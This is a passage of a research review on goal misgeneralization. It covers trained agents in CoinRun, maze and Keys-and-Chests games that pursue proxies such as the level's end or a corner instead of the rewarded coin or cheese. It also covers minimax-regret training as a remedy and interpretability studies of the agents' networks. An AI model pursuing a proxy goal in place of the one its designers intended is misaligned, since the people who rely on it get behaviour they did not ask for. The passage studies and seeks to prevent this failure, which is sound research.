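The model's score is about nine tenths of the way from blind guessing to the best score that any method of its kind could reach. It did nearly as well on training histories that Brown and Young left out of the fitting, with a divergence of 0.153. When they fitted it only to agents with one training stage and applied it to agents with two, the divergence rose to 0.185, still about half that of guessing.

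The model identified the preferred object in 87.71% of clear-cut cases. This drops to 79.03% if we exclude episodes that ended at neither object and consider only the choice between the two, which is probably the fairer comparison with the 89.73% from the Elo scores. Both of the model's percentages come from the data it was fitted to.

The model is almost no worse when it ignores the order of the stages, but much worse when it leaves out the first stage. Order does have an effect when goals overlap, but overall, what an agent trained on mattered much more than the order.

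Brown and Young trained only one agent for each training history. Averages over many agents can still be reliable, but the results of Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that a difference between two individual agents might be partly due to their seeds. Seed differences also limit how accurate a model can be if it predicts preferences from the training history alone. It makes the same prediction for every seed, so when two seeds lead to opposite preferences, it will be wrong about one of them.

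### Colour in one maze, shape in another

Langosco and colleagues' agent followed colour, but Brown and Young's agents on average followed shape more than colour. This difference needs explaining because both studies trained convolutional networks with PPO to find objects in mazes.

Brown and Young attribute their result to a known bias of convolutional networks towards shape. *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) supports this for image recognition. It reports a strong shape bias in all 15 copies of an image classifier trained with different seeds, although the bias varied a good deal during training. But *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) found that, on simple computer-drawn figures, every type of network tested relied overwhelmingly on colour when colour, shape, size and orientation all predicted the right answer equally well. Networks in general therefore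 seem to have no fixed preference between shape and colour.

The images are a more likely cause. Brown and Young drew each square of the maze with 16 by 16 pixels, enough to tell a ring from a cross. In the original yellow-line mazes, the agent saw the whole maze, up to 25 squares across, in 64 by 64 pixels, so an object could shrink to a few coloured dots with hardly any shape. The choice of objects matters too. In Brown and Young's mazes, crosses were the strongest feature, diamonds were much weaker, and black, the colour of the walls, was the weakest. A study with other shapes and colours could easily have had the opposite result. *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022) similarly found that the measured shape bias of image classifiers depended heavily on details of the task and the pictures, and rose as background textures became less prominent.

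The two studies also used different networks, and neither varied these factors one at a time, so this explanation remains a conjecture. But it fits the results of Ramanauskas and Şimşek, whose agents changed their preferences when the experimenters replaced the textured backgrounds with black.

### When every run agrees

Retraining revealed the underspecification in the yellow-line mazes, but would not have revealed it in CoinRun. CoinRun agents trained from different seeds made the same mistake, even though heading for the coin would have earned exactly as much reward in training. Some inductive bias must therefore have led them to learn the same behavior each time.

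D'Amour and colleagues illustrate this with a standard model of an epidemic, in which the number of infected people at first grows at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ measures how fast the disease spreads and $D$ is how long a person stays infectious. Early case counts reveal only this difference. A disease with $\beta = 0.5$ and $D = 10$ days produces the same early curve as one with $\beta = 0.6$ and $D = 5$ days, though the two epidemics later diverge. They show two equally good fits whose predicted peaks are orders of magnitude apart. The fit that the program returns depends on the value of $D$ where its search starts. A program that always starts from the same value will give the same forecast every time, even though the data don't determine that forecast.

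Neural networks can behave like this even when their starting points vary. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) reports that networks trained on artificial data in which every feature predicted the answer perfectly relied exclusively on the simplest one. In one test, there were 249 complex features and a single simple one. Performance stayed perfect when the experimenters scrambled all 249 complex features, but fell to chance when they scrambled the simple one. When they removed the simple feature, the networks learned to use the complex ones and reached 100% accuracy. The networks could therefore learn other perfect solutions, but training did not find them while the simple feature was present.

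The number of runs also limits what agreement between them can show. If ten runs all produce the same goal, that result is still statistically compatible with a different goal appearing in about one run in four. Hundreds of runs would only give a more precise estimate of how strong the inductive bias is.

When runs agree, checking how well the intended solution would have scored in training can rule out a structural failure, such as the one with the surgical ink. Ignoring the ink would have reduced training accuracy, while an agent that went for the coin would have earned just as much reward.

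An experimenter can also search for solutions that ordinary retraining misses. *Evading the Simplicity Bias* (2021) notes that new initial weights, reshuffled data and even different architectures tend to produce very similar solutions. It therefore trains a set of networks together on the same data and adds a penalty whenever two of them respond to the same parts of the input, which pushes some of the networks towards other features. If one of them fits the training data as well as the usual solution but behaves differently on other inputs, the task was underspecified, even if many ordinary runs all gave the usual solution.

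## Training with levels that separate the reward from its proxy

If an agent follows a proxy because training left the rewarded feature undetermined, training on levels where the proxy doesn't coincide with the reward should change what it pursues. An experimenter can vary the number of such levels in the training set while keeping the reward, the network and the learning algorithm the same. This test is informative even for CoinRun, where retraining with new seeds didn't help because agents from different seeds all made the same mistake.

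Langosco and colleagues trained CoinRun agents on different mixes of levels, with the coin at a random place in some levels and at the right-hand end in the rest. When just 2% of the levels had a randomly placed coin, the agents ran past the coin far less often in testing, and larger shares helped more.

In the replication by Shah and colleagues, the original agent had apparently learned nothing about the coin, yet new agents trained on modestly changed levels learned to seek it. This counts against the possibility that the new levels only strengthened an existing tendency. The earlier study left that possibility open because its original agent met the coin slightly more often than a policy that did not respond to the coin would have.

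Langosco and colleagues varied how often the coin moved, and a later study varied how far it moved. In each version of the game, the coin could be anywhere between a chosen point and the end of the level. Agents trained with the coin in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect it anywhere.

The training levels alone do not explain this result. An agent that ran right until the last fifth of the level, and only then looked for a coin, would have scored just as well in training but missed coins near the start. The new levels ruled out "reach the end" but not this more complicated proxy, so some inductive bias must have favoured the intended goal.

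The same approach worked less well in the maze. Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear anywhere within a region in the upper right corner and varied the region's size from 1 to 16. As the region grew, the agents did better on mazes with the cheese in any position, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. Langosco and colleagues found this somewhat surprising because the corner had become an imperfect guide to the cheese. It is unclear from the two experiments why a narrow range of positions was enough for coins but not for cheese.

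### How rare is too rare?

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Karim Abdel Sadek, Matthew Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues analyze training in which only a few levels separate the intended goal from its proxy. They call a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal in that level is also optimal for the intended goal. Let $V(\pi;\theta)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ in level $\theta$ under the intended goal. A level is $C$-distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls more than $C$ short of the maximum $V(\pi;\theta)$.

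In a maze, for example, the intended goal might be to reach the cheese and the proxy goal to reach the top left corner. If the cheese is in that corner, the maze is non-distinguishing, because the same shortest route reaches both. If the cheese is elsewhere and the mouse can reach both places, the maze is distinguishing, because the mouse could go to the corner and stay there. A maze where walls block every route to the cheese is also non-distinguishing, because no policy can earn any reward.

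The definition requires only that some proxy-optimal policy does badly on the true reward. If walls cut off the corner but not the cheese, no policy can reach the corner, so every policy is optimal for the proxy, including policies that avoid the cheese. The maze therefore counts as distinguishing, although a mouse that seeks the corner might still find the cheese. For this reason, Abdel Sadek and colleagues call these levels "possibly" distinguishing.

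As before, $\alpha$ is the share of distinguishing levels in training and $\beta$ the larger share after the shift. Suppose that a mouse earns 1 for reaching the cheese and nothing for anything else, so its return lies between 0 and 1. In 1% of the training mazes, the cheese is away from the corner. A mouse that always takes the shortest route to the corner does perfectly in the other 99% and loses at most 1 in each of the rest. Its average loss is at most

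$$0.99 \times 0 + 0.01 \times 1 = 0.01.$$

If training stops within 0.01 of the best possible average, it may stop at this mouse.

The first theorem generalizes this example. Real training never finds the exact optimum, so let $\varepsilon$ be the shortfall in average return at which it may stop. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, some policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best average return in training, pursues the proxy goal optimally in every level, and falls more than $\beta C$ short of the best return after the shift.

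The proof constructs this policy one level at a time, which is possible because policies in this theory observe the whole level and can behave differently in each one. In every distinguishing level, the policy behaves in a way that is optimal for the proxy and bad for the intended goal, which the definition guarantees is possible. In every other level, it behaves in any way that is optimal for the proxy. It loses nothing in the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level. Distinguishing levels make up a share $\alpha$ of the training levels, so the average loss in training is at most $\alpha$. After the shift, they make up a share $\beta$ of the levels, and the policy loses more than $C$ in each. With $\beta = 0.9$ and $C = 0.8$, the average loss is more than 0.72.

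We can also use these numbers to find when training rules the policy out. If the policy loses more than 0.8 in each distinguishing level and these levels make up 1% of training, it loses more than 0.008 on average, so training that gets within 0.008 of the optimum cannot produce this policy. Adding distinguishing levels increases the average loss from following the proxy, while better optimization rules out policies with smaller average losses.

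The theorem proves only that such a policy can pass training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues deliberately leave out inductive bias, so the theorem doesn't give the probability that training will produce a policy that pursues the proxy rather than one of the many other policies within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum.

### Selecting levels by regret

Their remedy is to stop training on a fixed mix of levels. They use the regret of a policy, which is the gap between the best return that any policy could get in a level and the return that this policy gets:

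$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta).$$

A second program, the adversary, chooses the mix of levels that makes the agent's average regret as large as possible. The objective, called minimax expected regret, is to find the policy with the smallest average regret under its worst mix. The adversary would give the corner-seeking mouse only mazes with the cheese outside the corner. The mouse's average loss from following the proxy would then rise from 0.01 to nearly 1.

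In their second theorem, Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax optimum also comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best return after the shift. The proof takes one line. Let $\Lambda$ stand for any mix of levels and $\Lambda_{\text{deploy}}$ for the mix after the shift. Then

$$G(\pi;\Lambda_{\text{deploy}}) \;\le\; \max_{\Lambda} G(\pi;\Lambda) \;\le\; \min_{\pi'} \max_{\Lambda} G(\pi';\Lambda) + \varepsilon \;=\; \varepsilon.$$

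The first step holds because the adversary could have chosen the mix after the shift. The second holds because the policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax optimum. The last holds because a policy that observes the whole level can be optimal in every level, so the smallest achievable worst-case regret is zero.

This guarantee doesn't depend on $\alpha$, and the designer doesn't need to know what the proxy is. If the adversary misses the worst mix by $\eta$, the bound weakens only from $\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon + \eta$. Conversely, a policy that comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best return under every possible mix is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax optimum.

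The guarantee is weaker when the agent can't see everything relevant. Suppose that some levels have two identical doors, with the cheese behind one of them and time to open only one. No policy can be right in both versions of such a level, and the best worst-case strategy is to guess, which gives a regret of about 0.5. The adversary can always impose this much regret, so reducing regret below 0.5 in other levels doesn't improve the agent's score on the objective. The agent could ignore the cheese half the time in mazes where it can see everything and still count as optimal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to an existing refinement of the objective that could address this.

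Training failed badly when the adversary instead chose the levels where the agent scored worst, because an agent also scores badly in levels that nobody could solve. In the mazes with the cheese mostly in the corner, about 18% of randomly generated levels had no route to the cheese, but such levels made up around 80% of the adversary's selection in most runs. The agents got almost no reward to learn from and did poorly even on ordinary mazes. Unsolvable levels have no regret, since the best possible return in them is zero, so an adversary that seeks to maximize regret gains nothing by choosing them.

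### Three gridworlds

To test these ideas, Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three maze games on 13 by 13 grids. In the first, the proxy is the top left corner. In the second, it is a dish that usually holds the cheese, and touching the dish ends the episode. The third is a version of Keys and Chests. Its ordinary levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, while its distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests. They describe the proxy in this game as a reward for keys as well as chests.

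The experiments varied $\alpha$, the share of distinguishing levels in the training mix, from one in 100,000 to one in ten, with 0 and 1 for comparison. Domain randomization, the ordinary method, draws a new batch of levels at random from this fixed mix for every round of PPO. The trained agents were then tested on 256 distinguishing levels.

With ordinary training, agents in the corner maze and in Keys and Chests pursued the proxy unless at least about 10% of the training levels separated it from the reward. In the dish maze, about 1% was enough to prevent this. The agents that failed were still competent. They did well on ordinary levels, and in the two cheese mazes they reliably reached the corner or the dish on the test levels. In Keys and Chests, they carried more keys than they could use.

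Each batch had 256 mazes with 128 steps in each, so 200 million steps of training covered about 1.6 million mazes. When 1% of the mazes had displaced cheese, the agent saw about 16,000 of them, so its failures in the corner maze did not come from a shortage of examples. But an average batch contained only two or three of these mazes, and the others gave the agent no reason to prefer the cheese to the corner.

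The researchers compared ordinary training with two methods that approximate the regret-seeking adversary. The first, robust prioritized level replay, keeps a store of 4,096 levels. It repeatedly draws new levels from the same mix, estimates the agent's regret in each, keeps those where regret is highest, and trains the agent only on levels from the store. The second, ACCEL, also makes small random changes to stored levels and keeps the changed levels where regret is high. In the main experiments, these edits could move walls or the mouse's starting point but could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. Once the store contained a distinguishing level, though, they could produce many variants of it.

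Both methods require the best possible return in a level, which is usually unknown. The practical estimate subtracts the agent's recent average return from the highest return it has obtained there. For comparison, the researchers also computed the best return exactly. In the cheese mazes, this takes only a shortest-path calculation, since cheese $d$ steps away is worth $\gamma^{d-1}$. In Keys and Chests, their program checks 21,600 orders of collecting keys and opening chests.

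In the corner maze, every combination of method and estimate produced agents that went for the cheese when 1% of the levels were distinguishing, a tenth of the share ordinary training had needed. ACCEL with exact regret was robust in all three games, even when only one training level in 100,000 was distinguishing. At that rate, ordinary training in the cheese mazes would include about 16 distinguishing levels in total. In most cases, the adversary selected distinguishing levels far more often than they occurred in the mix, even without labels identifying them.

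The exception was Keys and Chests with estimated regret, where ACCEL did worse than ordinary training. Chests are scarce in the distinguishing levels, so an agent rarely gets a high return there by luck. Suppose an agent could open three chests in a level but has only ever opened one. Its best return and its recent average would be nearly equal, so the estimated regret would be close to zero even though two chests remain closed. An adversary that relies on this estimate discards the levels the agent would learn most from. The error hurt ACCEL more than it hurt simple replay, apparently because ACCEL has more freedom to change levels, so bad estimates distort its choice of levels more.

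For each training setup in the corner maze, the researchers tested one agent on 122 versions of a maze that differed only in where the cheese was. Agents trained with the better methods or with more distinguishing levels reached the cheese in more positions, but some of them still failed to reach it in certain positions. In a separate experiment, the distinguishing levels had the cheese only in a region around the corner, much as in Langosco and colleagues' maze. Ordinary training did poorly whatever the size of the region, while the regret-based methods succeeded in some cases.

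### What the remedy requires

The second theorem covers only shifts to levels that the adversary could have chosen. The practical methods are even more limited because they mostly work with levels they have already sampled. As levels that distinguish the reward from its proxy became rarer, the adversary found fewer of them, and every method except ACCEL with exact regret failed while their share, $\alpha$, was still positive. When $\alpha = 0$ and edits preserved the type of level, no distinguishing levels were available to the adversary.

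Abdel Sadek and colleagues got correct behaviour at $\alpha = 0$ by letting ACCEL's edits move the cheese freely or change the numbers of keys and chests. The adversary then produced distinguishing levels and kept them, even with estimated regret. Someone still had to write an editor that could move the cheese, which requires much less knowledge than recognising the corner as a proxy but does require assuming that the cheese's position might vary.

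According to Shah and colleagues, the main difficulty with more varied training is that designers have to anticipate every relevant kind of variety before they use the system. They note that people often fail to do this even for image classifiers, where the task is relatively simple. For the partner-following agent, the missing variety is now obvious. After seeing the agent follow bad partners, its makers suggested training it with a wider range of partners so that it learns to be selective about whom it copies.

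Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that the reward is correct in the distinguishing levels. They acknowledge that it may not be, because a designer is most likely to have overlooked unusual situations. Their method protects against goal misgeneralization but could amplify this kind of reward misspecification. If the reward function mistakenly rewards unwanted behaviour in a rare level, an agent that behaves well there has high regret. The adversary, which selects levels with high regret, will then keep choosing that level until the agent learns the unwanted behaviour.

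### No evidence and too little incentive

The experiments cover two situations that are easy to confuse because the agent behaves the same way in both. When $\alpha = 0$, as in the original CoinRun and corner maze, the training levels do not distinguish the intended goal from the proxy. The first theorem then applies even with $\varepsilon = 0$, so a perfect optimizer with unlimited levels could still return the proxy-seeking policy.

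When $\alpha$ is small but positive, the policy that goes for the cheese earns more reward on the training levels than the one that goes for the corner, so a perfect optimizer would reject the corner policy. But the difference may be too small to affect what the agent learns in practice. Monster Gridworld is probably an example, since always preferring shields reduced the agent's reward only slightly in the short training episodes.

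Two results support the view that the problem with rare levels is a weak incentive rather than missing information. Prioritized replay draws levels from the same mix as ordinary training, yet in the corner maze it succeeded with 1% distinguishing levels, where ordinary training failed. It examines more levels before choosing which to train on, but ordinary training already had about 16,000 displaced cheeses available. In the dish maze, Abdel Sadek and colleagues continued ordinary training well beyond the usual 200 million steps. With 0.1% distinguishing levels, the agents gradually stopped misgeneralizing, as expected if more training reduces $\varepsilon$. At lower shares, extra training helped less and less, and 1.5 billion steps did not match what most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million.

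Whether to call the second situation underspecification depends on what counts as fitting the training data "about equally well". D'Amour and colleagues treated 50 image classifiers as equally good when their accuracies had a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. By a similar standard, a mouse that loses a hundredth of its return is measurably worse than one that always finds the cheese, but a mouse that loses a thousandth might pass as equal. Underspecification in this practical sense is a matter of degree, unlike identifiability. With unlimited data and a perfect optimizer, any positive share of distinguishing levels would eventually be enough to tell the two goals apart.

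Rare distinguishing levels therefore seem best described as underspecification at the precision of actual training, not as a failure of identifiability. When these levels are rare, a designer can detect the mistake during training by scoring the agent separately on the mazes where the cheese is out of place, and giving those mazes more weight can correct it. When $\alpha = 0$, training includes no such mazes, so the designer has to create them or rely on inductive bias.

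Inductive bias also affects how well rare distinguishing levels prevent goal misgeneralization. In the dish maze, the researchers encoded the dish's position in six layers of the network's input and the cheese's position in only one, to make the dish easier to learn. When they gave the dish a single layer as well, even ordinary training was fairly robust at small values of $\alpha$. With extra layers for the dish, the regret-based methods did about as well as with one, but ordinary training became significantly more prone to goal misgeneralization, although the reward and the share of distinguishing levels had not changed. The thresholds of 1% and 10% are therefore specific to these games and networks, and Langosco and colleagues' success with 2% in CoinRun does not conflict with them.

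## What is found inside the trained networks

An agent that runs past a coin may never have formed an internal signal for coins, may have formed one and lost it because it made no difference to reward, or may still detect the coin while its moves depend on something else. The behaviour looks the same in every case, so researchers have examined the activations of trained networks during play. The main studies looked at finished networks and therefore can't distinguish a lost signal from one that never formed. They can show whether a network detects the rewarded object. If it does, non-realizability is unlikely to explain why it fails to pursue that object.

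### The critic and the actor in CoinRun

Langosco and colleagues first tested the critic, which estimates future reward. They compared its estimates on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

They then tested the actor, which chooses the moves, in levels where the agent could pass through the end wall. The critic's estimate typically peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin had been in training. An actor that maximized this estimate would have stopped there or come back. Instead, the agent kept moving right through the wall all 114 times it got there. The critic had therefore learned a proxy close to "be at the wall", while the actor had learned "move right".

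The actor and critic could learn different proxies because the actor does not use the critic's output when it chooses a move. In this agent, they shared the convolutional layers that process the image, but each had its own output layers. The critic also had a different task, which was to predict how soon the reward would come. After discounting, a 10-point coin is worth about 7.4 points from 300 steps away and 9.95 from 5 steps away, so the end wall is a useful cue. The actor had to choose a move, and the right move was usually rightward at both distances. Training episodes ended at the coin, so the agent never got past the wall, where the two proxies differ.

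Langosco and colleagues attribute the mismatch between actor and critic to different inductive biases, but the difference between their tasks may explain much of it. *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) argues that accurate value estimates can require features that a good policy doesn't need, including spurious ones. In its Procgen experiments, agents trained on more levels generalized better even though their critics had larger errors at the end of training. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that the actor and critic specialize when they have separate networks. The actor's features then carry more information about which action connects two successive observations, and less about how one observation predicts the next. The critic's features change in the opposite way.

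This split between actor and critic makes the problem harder to fix. Langosco and colleagues point out that an actor could pursue a proxy even if its critic had learned the true value function.

### A coin detector in another CoinRun agent

An earlier study seems to conflict with these results. In *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues trained an agent on the original CoinRun for about two billion steps, ten times as long as Langosco and colleagues did. In the third of the agent's five convolutional layers, they found a feature that responded strongly to coins and usually raised the critic's estimate. Once, a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, set off the coin feature and raised the estimate from 95% to 98% for a single step.

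They found the feature by attribution, which divides a network's output among the signals that produced it. Let $A(x)$ be the layer's activations, the numbers it computes from the image $x$, and let $F$ be the rest of the network, so that the critic's estimate is $V(x) = F(A(x))$. The attribution is

$$A(x) \odot \int_0^1 \nabla F(\alpha A(x))\, d\alpha,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two lists of numbers entry by entry, and $\alpha$ here scales the activations up from zero. The entries add up to $V(x) - F(0)$, so each activation gets a definite share of the estimate. A further calculation groups the activations into a few features, such as coins, buzzsaws and enemies moving left.

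Yet in levels with a displaced coin, the same published network ignored the coin and ran to the end. The coin's positive attribution also mostly disappeared there. Either the feature responded less to a coin in an unfamiliar place, or the later layers gave the feature less weight. The first explanation is plausible because the agent is always in the middle of the screen, so a coin it has just run past is in the left half, where coins never appeared during training.

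The attribution on ordinary levels could not have predicted this failure. Hilton and colleagues explain why with a toy example. Suppose the estimate should rise by 2 points when the end of the level comes into view. A critic could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the long wall, or it could add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both give the same estimates in training, where every level ends with a coin and a wall. Their estimates differ only when a coin or a wall appears without the other. Langosco and colleagues' critic seems to have learned a third split, which assigns nearly all of the increase to the wall. Training therefore underspecifies the critic as well as the agent's behaviour, and a positive attribution to the coin describes only the split that one network happened to learn.

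Simpler attribution maps have similar limits. Langosco and colleagues computed how sensitive their critic's estimate was to each pixel and found that the maps highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin. They could not tell from the maps whether the coin still mattered somewhat, and they ignored the sign of each pixel's effect because it was hard to interpret. Comparing images with and without a coin gives better evidence.

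Hilton and colleagues checked their method by editing the network's weights to remove the buzzsaw feature, then testing the network on 10,000 levels. The share of levels it lost to buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while its losses to enemies hardly changed. This confirms that the feature helped the agent avoid buzzsaws. But when they left the network unedited and made the buzzsaws invisible, it lost 32.20% of levels to them, so the edit had only about two fifths of the effect of hiding the buzzsaws. The network must have had other ways of detecting them. Hilton and colleagues made similar edits for left-moving enemies but did not test the coin feature this way.

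In the same study, some features appear never to have formed in an agent that Hilton and colleagues trained on only 100 fixed levels. Its features focused on irrelevant background objects. Its value estimate rose smoothly, which suggests that it had memorized how many steps were left. Two such agents completed 62% and 64% of unseen levels, compared with over 99% for agents trained on 100,000 levels. Hilton and colleagues suggest that networks form recognizable features for whatever varies across the training levels, though they call this hypothesis "highly unproven".

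### A maze network drawn to both the cheese and the corner

The most detailed evidence comes from one of the mouse agents. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained with the cheese somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares at the upper right. The difference between this network and the one trained with the cheese always in the corner square turns out to matter.

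Mini and colleagues sampled 10,000 mazes and kept the 5,239 in which the network had to choose between the cheese and the corner. In these mazes, the cheese was outside the training region, and the routes to the cheese and the corner split at what they call the decision square. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. In the rest, it reached the corner or neither.

Whether the network reached the cheese or the corner depended partly on the maze. It was less likely to reach cheese that was far from the corner, many steps from the decision square, or far from that square in a straight line. A regression on these three distances correctly predicted the outcome in 82.4% of held-out mazes. Always guessing "cheese" would be right 71.4% of the time, so the regression eliminates a little over a third of the errors. Distance from the corner was the most informative. Leaving it out reduced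 accuracy to 75.9%, while leaving out either of the others lowered it by less than one percentage point.

The agent's pursuit of the cheese depends partly on straight-line distance, which should be irrelevant to an agent that has to walk around walls. Mini and colleagues take this as a sign that seeing the cheese nearby triggers the pursuit, though they are more confident about the effect of route length. The network may therefore not have been detecting distant cheese at all.

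Experiments on the network's activations suggest that it often used the position of the cheese to choose its move. About halfway through the network is a layer with 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze. Researchers inspected the grids and found 11 channels with high activations at the position of the cheese. They then replaced the activations in these channels with those from another maze. The network's most probable move at the decision square changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

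They could also redirect the network by hand. Setting a single activation in one channel to a large positive value, out of 32,768 activations in the layer, often sent the mouse towards the matching part of the maze. To measure this, they removed the cheese and computed

$$P = \left(\prod_{i=0}^{n-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\right)^{1/n},$$

where $\pi(a_i \mid s_i)$ is the probability of taking the correct step $i$ on the $n$-step route to a target square. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, $P$ averaged 0.647 over all targets when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. These are averages per step, not the chance of arriving. A mouse with a probability of 0.647 at each of ten steps would follow the whole route without a mistake only about 1% of the time.

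The edits worked less well for targets far from the route to the corner, and the mouse sometimes ignored them, just as it sometimes ignored real cheese. When the replacement activations came from a maze with cheese at the bottom right, the mouse usually went to the top right anyway. An artificial signal for cheese can thus be present in the middle of the network without determining where the mouse goes. The same probably happens with real cheese in at least some of the mazes where the mouse ignores it. The network seems to contain a representation of the rewarded object that controls the mouse's movement only in some situations.

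Mini and colleagues also computed a "cheese vector", the layer's activations for a maze with cheese minus its activations for the same maze without cheese. Subtracting this vector made the mouse much less likely to turn towards the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the corner drew the mouse there, but subtracting it did not keep the mouse away. Subtracting the cheese vector usually had the same effect as hiding the cheese, and a vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. These results fit a detector that marks where the cheese is, and do not suggest a separate quantity for how strongly the network is drawn to cheese.

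Some of the evidence is weaker than the demonstrations suggest. In a control on 30 mazes, Mini and colleagues measured how much replacing the 11 channels changed the network's move probabilities, averaged over every open square. The change was 1.26% when the cheese positions were random and 0.88% when they matched. If the channels carried only the position of the cheese, the second figure should have been close to zero. Replacing 11 other channels chosen at random changed the probabilities less, by 0.54% and 0.60%. The original 11 are therefore more sensitive to the position of the cheese than other channels, but they also carry other information. Moving the real cheese redirected the mouse more reliably than any edit, so the network must have further mechanisms for finding cheese. Mini and colleagues did not identify these mechanisms, or any comparable channels for the corner.

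### Goal signals in other agents

More recent work has found goal-related signals in very different agents. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The agent's network formed internal plans that linked boxes to targets, even in levels with no player. A goal-related signal can therefore survive a drastic distribution shift, which makes it less likely that agents fail to pursue displaced coins and cheese simply because unfamiliar levels disrupt everything inside their networks.

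*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) studied a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, as it navigated grid worlds. The researchers trained probes, small networks that estimate a chosen quantity from another network's activations. The probes recovered the distance to the goal with an average error of about three steps, both before and after the model had reasoned about its route. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it to choose a move. Mini and colleagues provide stronger evidence of use because they edited a network's activations and saw its behaviour change. Neither of the newer studies examined an agent known to have learned a proxy goal, so they do not directly test why the coin or the cheese stopped controlling the agent's behaviour.

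### One goal or several tendencies

Mini and colleagues describe the network they studied as pursuing several goals depending on the context, and its training helps explain how this could happen. Goal misgeneralization is usually described as an agent learning one of two candidate goals, such as the cheese or the corner, but neither alone fits this network.

Suppose, as a simplification, that a network scores each move by

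$$\lambda c + (1-\lambda) k,$$

where $c$ is how much the move shortens the route to the cheese, $k$ is how much it shortens the route to the corner, and the weight $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, can vary with the situation. In the training mazes, the two routes were usually the same until the mouse was near the cheese. On the shared part, the same move is best for both, so every value of $\lambda$ earns the same reward. Training constrains $\lambda$ only after the routes part, typically with the cheese a few steps away, and there the cheese has to win. A mouse that heads for the upper right and turns towards any cheese it comes close to would have done very well. In a test maze with the cheese elsewhere, the routes may part when the cheese is still far away, and training has said little about what $\lambda$ should be there.

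On this account, training leaves open a range of mixtures of the two goals, from pure cheese-seeking to pure corner-seeking. This is still underspecification, and it leaves more possibilities open than a choice between two goals would. Non-realizability is a poor explanation for this network's behaviour, since the network detects the cheese and usually reaches it. The intermediate behaviour of the agent in Monster Gridworld, which collected too many shields but still went after apples, may have a similar explanation.

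Not every agent is such a mixture. Mini and colleagues also looked at networks trained with other cheese regions. In all 13 networks with regions of three by three squares or larger, the mouse was less likely to reach cheese that was farther from the corner. The networks trained with one-by-one and two-by-two regions did not pursue cheese outside the upper right. In the one-by-one case, the cheese was always in the corner square, so the routes to the cheese and to the corner were the same. Training therefore put no constraint on $\lambda$, and inductive bias apparently set it close to zero. Mini and colleagues analyzed activations in the five-by-five network, and it is not known whether the one-by-one network detects cheese without acting on it.

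A mouse that goes for nearby cheese and otherwise for the corner could equally be described as having several goals or a single, more complicated one. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, and that looking inside a network raises similar problems of definition to observing its behaviour. Consistent choices don't show which description is right either. The agents in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* ranked objects fairly consistently, yet those trained on a greater variety of colours and shapes also pursued more kinds of objects. The goal is underspecified under either description, because training determined what the mouse does near the upper right and left its behaviour elsewhere open.

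Langosco and colleagues trained only one network for each region size, so the 71.4% figure comes from a single training run and doesn't show how much the mixture varies between networks. Another five-by-five network might divide its visits between the cheese and the corner quite differently, since the agents that Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained from different seeds often had opposite preferences.

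## Was the reward wrong, or did training leave the goal open?

The experiments support underspecification for most of these game-playing agents, but some researchers would still say that the designers specified the task wrongly. Part of the disagreement comes from using "objective" for three things. Shah and colleagues separate them with a scheme from a 2018 article by Ortega, Maini and DeepMind's safety team. The ideal objective is what the designers want. The design objective is what they use to build the system, which in a game is the reward function. The revealed objective is whatever best describes what the system does.

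Reward misspecification is a gap between the ideal and design objectives, and goal misgeneralization is a gap between the design and revealed objectives. Many writers call these outer and inner misalignment, respectively. In CoinRun, the designers wanted the agent to get the coin and gave it 10 points for touching the coin, so the ideal and design objectives matched. The gap between the design and revealed objectives appeared only in the agent's behaviour after the coin moved.

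Shah and colleagues conclude that the feedback in such cases was underspecified rather than incorrect, because several goals were consistent with it. Langosco and colleagues likewise say that the mapping from state to reward was underspecified in CoinRun and their mazes. They don't say this about Keys and Chests, which they introduce as a different type of example because its proxy did not match the reward perfectly.

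That mapping was underspecified in what an agent could learn about it from the training levels, even though the game's program defines a reward for every state. Suppose the designers had instead wanted the agent to reach the end of the level, and had rewarded that with 10 points. Because the coin was always at the end, every training episode would have produced the same rewards at the same moments, and the same random seed would have produced the same network. That network would then have passed the test it actually failed.

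Shah and colleagues also give an example simple enough to check by hand. An assistant learns to book flights from the past choices of a user, Alice. It assumes that she scores each flight by

$$\theta_c \times \text{price} + \theta_s \times \text{stops} + \theta_n \times \text{night},$$

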